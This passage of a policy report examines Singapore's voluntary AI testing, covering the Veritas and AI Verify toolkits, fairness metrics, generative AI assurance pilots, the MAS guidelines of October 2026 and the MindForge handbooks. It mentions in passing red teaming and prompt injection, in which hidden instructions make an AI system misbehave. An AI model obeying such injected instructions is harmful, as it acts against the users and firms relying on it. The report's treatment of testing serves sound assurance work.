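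The standalone Veritas tool was last released on 26 April 2023, as version 2.0.2, according to piwheels. That was two months before MAS announced Veritas Toolkit 2.0, so the standalone package appears not to have changed since the announcement. AI Verify's base library has had several updates since April 2025, including version 2.1.0 that August, and has since reached 2.2.1, according to DepScope's *aiverify-test-engine*. The code that the Veritas plugin runs on has therefore been maintained more recently, though this does not prove that anyone is actively improving the plugin itself.

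The plugin is therefore normally the better choice for new users. Existing users may have a reason to keep the old tool for a while, because its PyPI page has two example notebooks that the plugin's page lacks. One shows how to create a new use case, and the other shows how to test a model written outside Python with custom measures. The plugin may still be able to do both, but a bank that depends on either would do well to test the plugin before switching.

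The Veritas plugin probably has few users. DepScope lists 112 downloads a week for the base library that all of AI Verify's official plugins use, so relatively few people seem to install the Veritas plugin from PyPI. The figure is only a rough guide, because automated systems can inflate download counts and people who install the software in other ways may not be counted. The Foundation's main page for the toolkit doesn't mention Veritas, so a bank starting there would have to look in the technical documentation to find the tests written for its industry.

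## What voluntary testing can and cannot do

Voluntary testing has given companies in Singapore practical ways to measure some of the risks of conventional AI models. There is much less evidence that many companies use these methods, or that outsiders rely on the results. In finance, MAS has since gone further and issued guidelines that its supervisors can use to assess firms. The guidelines start to apply in October 2027.

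The official case for voluntary testing, spread over several years of statements, comes down to four premises:

- Companies can turn principles such as fairness into checks with objective results.
- Companies will run those checks even though no law compels them.
- The results give customers, business partners and regulators a reason to trust a system.
- Methods for testing AI are immature, so a government should gain experience with them before it writes binding rules.

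### Turning principles into checks

This premise has the best evidence. Veritas turned FEAT's rule against unjustified disadvantage into error rates that a bank can calculate for each group of customers. Two free tools, IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn, already offered similar measures, but they were made for data scientists, and risk and compliance staff found them hard to use. In a bank, one team usually builds a model and another reviews it. If the reviewers cannot run or read the tests, they have to take the builders' word for the results. AI Verify's web interface and reports make an independent review easier.

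The main objection is that a measurement does not decide what is fair. There is no generally accepted baseline for most fairness measures, and the measures can conflict. Take two groups of 100 loan applicants. In group A, 80 would repay, and in group B, 50 would. A model approves 90% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would default, in both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
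| Approved, would repay | 72 | 45 |
| Approved, would default | 4 | 10 |
| Total approved | 76 | 55 |
| Share of approved borrowers who default | 5% | 18% |

The model's error rates are identical for the two groups, so it passes one common test of fairness. But approved borrowers in group B default more than three times as often, so it fails another test, which requires approved borrowers in both groups to carry the same level of risk. When groups repay at different rates, no imperfect model can pass both tests completely. The bank, not the software, has to decide which test matters more.

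The seven financial institutions that piloted the Veritas method also learned more about organisation than about metrics. MAS's June 2023 release listed three lessons: firms need to use a consistent framework across the countries they work in, match the amount of governance to the risk of each use, and train their staff. These lessons are sensible, but they came from members of the consortium that designed the method, and they give little evidence of whether any customer got a fairer decision.

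### Testing without a legal duty

Some companies test voluntarily. There were seven Veritas pilots, and IBM, Singapore Airlines and the recruitment technology company X0PA described their use of AI Verify in short case studies. However, the open-source project had only 14 active contributors in its early days, and the low download figures for the current software do not suggest a surge since then. The best measure would be the number of systems companies have tested, but there seems to be no public count.

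Even if many companies volunteered, selection would still be a problem. A company with good data and a careful review team can test its model easily and expects a good result. A company with a poor model has more to lose from testing, though its customers most need the test. Companies can also choose which results to publish. If a lender tests four models and publishes only the best report, that report may be accurate but still give a misleading picture of the lender.

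Companies have commercial reasons to test. A bank can make a test report a condition of buying software, for example, and a supplier that refuses may lose the sale. Testing can also reveal a fault before it becomes expensive. These incentives are probably strongest for large companies that sell to other companies, and weakest where the person affected is a job applicant or borrower who didn't choose the system.

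Banks' participation in Veritas is weak evidence that voluntary testing would work in other sectors. MAS licenses and inspects banks, so they have more reason than a retailer or recruitment agency would to accept its invitation to join a consortium.

### Whether a report earns trust

An AI Verify report records that someone ran particular tests on a particular model and dataset. IMDA itself has said that such testing does not guarantee that a system is safe or unbiased. To judge the report, a reader needs to know who chose the test data and the fairness measure, and whether the company has changed the model since the tests.

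Singapore's main response is to bring in outside testers. A specialist firm has less reason than the developers to choose flattering settings, and it may notice risks they overlooked. The accreditation scheme announced in 2026 should also make it easier to find a competent tester. It does less to make testers independent, because the company still chooses and pays them and agrees on what to test. The company can also keep a bad result private. Financial auditing has a similar conflict of interest, but the law requires many companies to be audited and imposes duties on auditors.

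AI Verify also maps onto international standards. A company that has collected documents for AI Verify can reuse many of them for ISO/IEC 42001, under which an outside body can audit and certify how the company manages AI. The mapping also makes the checks more familiar to foreign customers. However, an AI Verify report is still not a certificate. The ISO standard covers the management of AI across an organisation, so even a certified company could still have an unfair credit model.

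Trust therefore depends less on the toolkit than on the arrangements around it, such as who can see the data and ask for another test. A bank's own risk team can do both, so it can learn a lot from a report, but a rejected borrower can do neither.

### Generative AI

The Veritas fairness tests need a clear decision, a true outcome to compare it with, and the groups people belong to, so they suit conventional predictive models. A chatbot that answers questions about mortgages has none of these in a convenient form. Two differently worded answers can both be right, and an accurate answer can leave out a fee the customer needed to know about.

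Testers can still check a chatbot for bias, but they have to design the comparison themselves. For example, they could send the same mortgage question under names that suggest different sexes or ethnic groups and see whether the advice changes. They have to decide what counts as a meaningful change, since many chatbots vary their wording even when the question is identical.

Singapore built separate tools and trials for generative AI. In October 2023, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation set up a Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox, with a draft catalogue of evaluation methods, to bring together model developers, app developers and outside testers. Project Moonshot followed in 2024. It combines benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a way of scoring the answers, with red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful or incorrect output. Benchmarks make systems easier to compare,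 and red teaming can find problems that the benchmarks don't cover.

The Global AI Assurance Pilot in 2025 moved from models to the applications that companies actually use. It had 16 pairs, each matching a company that had deployed a generative AI application with a specialist tester. IMDA and the Foundation drew four main lessons from it:

- The risks worth testing depend on the use. A hospital's summarising tool and a bank's chatbot can fail in very different ways.
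- Suitable test data rarely exist in advance, so testers often have to create them.
- Testing only the final output may not be enough. If an application first searches a company's documents and then writes an answer, testers may need to check each step.
- Language models can help to grade answers, but people need to check the grading carefully.

A model that grades a chatbot's answers can overstate the number of harmful ones even if it seems fairly accurate. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 20 are harmful, and the grading model catches 90% of the harmful answers but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag 18 harmful answers and 49 harmless ones, so nearly three-quarters of its flags would be false alarms, and it would miss two harmful answers. A company that reported all 67 flags as failures would be reporting more than three times the true number.

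In July 2025, IMDA and the Foundation turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. It also covers AI agents, which can use other software to carry out tasks, and risks such as data leaks and prompt injection (hidden instructions that make a system misbehave). IMDA's 2025 draft starter kit for testing applications covered data leaks, adversarial prompts, false statements and undesirable content.

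The pilot is good evidence that outside testers can examine generative AI in real use. It also weakens the case for a single toolkit for everyone. If tests and data have to fit each application, a company needs skilled people more than software, and its results will be harder to compare with another company's.

### From voluntary testing to supervision

Finance is the best place to examine the fourth premise, that experience should come before rules. MAS published FEAT in 2018 and worked with the industry on Veritas until 2023. On 5 December 2024, it published recommendations on managing the risks of AI models. Mondaq's *Managing Artificial Intelligence* describes these recommendations as part of an incremental effort. MAS issued the draft guidelines in November 2025 and the final ones on 7 October 2026.

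The sequence fits the officials' argument but does not prove that the Veritas tests shaped the guidelines. The clearest similarity is that both the seven pilot firms and MAS favoured matching controls to risk. Regulators commonly take that approach, so MAS could have adopted it without Veritas.

Waiting also has a drawback for borrowers. Almost eight years passed between FEAT and the guidelines, and firms will have had nearly ten years by the final deadline. Existing laws and MAS's general supervision applied throughout, but a borrower with a complaint about a biased model had to rely on the bank having taken FEAT seriously. Singapore gave firms methods before imposing obligations, whereas the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, with credit scoring among the high-risk uses, while standards bodies were still working on the technical standards that would help companies comply.

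### The MAS guidelines of October 2026

The guidelines cover every financial institution, and firms can adopt them in two phases, according to Tan (2026), in *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector*. They should meet Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027, and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. Digital Policy Alert gives the subjects for each date:

| Date | What firms should have in place |
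|---|---|
| 7 October 2027 | Oversight of AI and systems for managing its risks |
| 7 October 2028 | Controls across the life cycle of each AI system, and the capability to carry them out |

Firms therefore have to organise themselves first. Testing individual systems, where Veritas and AI Verify could help most, comes in the second phase.

The guidelines are not law, although Digital Policy Alert calls them "requirements" that enter into force. MAS explains that, generally, ignoring one of its guidelines is not an offence and brings no civil penalty, but how well a firm follows it can affect MAS's assessment of the firm's risk. In *From principles to practice*, Hogan Lovells calls the draft non-binding but expects MAS to be more likely to look at AI governance in routine inspections and reviews. The guidelines therefore put considerably more pressure on a bank than a voluntary toolkit does.

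Under the draft, a firm would keep an inventory of its AI uses and rate the risk of each, much as MAS had already recommended to banks. A model that approves home loans would probably count as high-risk, so it would need thorough testing. A tool that suggests titles for internal slides would need much less.

Some in the industry thought the draft still went too far. In its response to MAS, the Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (ASIFMA, 2026) welcomed the consultation but called the definition of AI "overly broad" and argued that full governance of low-impact internal tools would be disproportionate, according to Global Trading's *MAS’s AI proposals “overly broad”, industry says*. It preferred the OECD's definition. The final guidelines still cover all forms of AI, but firms can decide how best to meet them given the nature and scale of their AI use. That partly answers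 the objection, although a firm must still find and rate its minor tools before it can justify light controls.

MAS also expects firms to answer for AI that others develop or run for them, as CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reported. FEAT already had this rule for purchased models. The rule matters more now that many firms build services on a few large companies' language models, which they cannot fully inspect. A bank could test how such a model behaves in its own chatbot, but it would rely on the supplier for information about the training data.

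### The MindForge handbook

Project MindForge is the closest thing Veritas has to a successor. MAS announced it in June 2023 to study generative AI in finance, and Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Project MindForge* describes it as "driven by the Veritas Initiative". Its first phase produced a risk framework. Hogan Lovells says this phase ended in November 2023, while Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook* dates the white paper to May 2024. Rajah & Tann Asia says the phase ended in November 2025, but this is probably a mistake, because the consortium released a handbook from the second phase that month.

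The second phase expanded the project to include insurers and capital market firms as well as banks, and to cover conventional models and agents as well as generative AI. The project's members in this phase included 12 banks, eight insurers, four capital market firms, industry associations, and four technology and consulting partners (Accenture, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft). They wrote a handbook for executives, followed in March 2026 by a detailed operational handbook with case studies.

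The package, which MAS calls an AI risk management toolkit, is mainly guidance, unlike the Veritas software. The handbook for executives has 17 "considerations", from the board's responsibilities to staff training. Several concern testing. Firms should choose relevant metrics when they build a system, test it thoroughly before deployment, monitor it afterwards and keep track of changes.

The handbook is voluntary, but firms have a good reason to read it because it supports the MAS guidelines and follows the same structure. Having the industry write it probably made the advice more practical. It also means that firms, together with technology companies that sell them AI, helped describe the good practice by which a supervisor may later judge those firms. MAS can limit this conflict of interest by treating the handbook as one way to meet its expectations, and by asking for more where a firm's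 risks are unusual.

### A toolkit report as evidence for a supervisor

MAS wrote the draft guidelines to complement FEAT, and the operational handbook expressly builds on it, according to Hogan Lovells. Their connection with the Veritas and AI Verify software is weaker. Linklaters mentions the Veritas method and toolkit as background to MindForge, but Hogan Lovells' summary of the two documents mentions neither Veritas nor AI Verify. MAS does not appear to have given reports from either toolkit a special status.

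A bank could still include a report in the records it shows to a supervisor. Under the draft, firms should document their work well enough for an independent party to understand it and potentially repeat it. The table compares some of the draft's expectations, as Hogan Lovells summarises them, with what a combined Veritas and AI Verify report could probably contribute.

| Expectation in the draft | What a report could contribute | What the bank would still need |
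|---|---|---|
| Inventory of AI uses | An entry for the system tested | A list covering the whole firm |
| Evaluation and testing | Fairness and robustness results | Tests for other risks, and reasons for accepting the results |
| Transparency and explainability | Figures for how much each input mattered | Explanations that customers can understand |
| Data management | Checklist answers on quality and origin | The records behind the answers |
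| Human oversight | Checklist answers on who can intervene | Evidence that people do intervene |
| Third-party AI | Checklist answers about suppliers | Information from the suppliers themselves |
| Reproducibility | Checklist answers on version records | The code, data and settings |

A report on a conventional credit model could save a bank a lot of work. It would be most convincing if the bank's own reviewers, or an outside tester, had repeated the main tests. The Veritas part would add little to a report on a chatbot.

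AI agents will be even harder to test because an agent might read an email, look up an account and move money, and could make a mistake at each step, whereas a wrong credit score is a single error that a bank can count. In July 2026, MAS and industry partners were developing a separate framework of safeguards for agents, according to *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents* (Lim, 2026). MAS's new Future of Finance Institute, which began work in November, will also develop good practices for deploying agents, according to *MAS’ Future of Finance Institute starts operations with AI focus* (Tan, 2026). MAS plans to ask the financial sector in 2027 what further guidance on agents would be useful, so here too it is working with firms on methods before settling its expectations.
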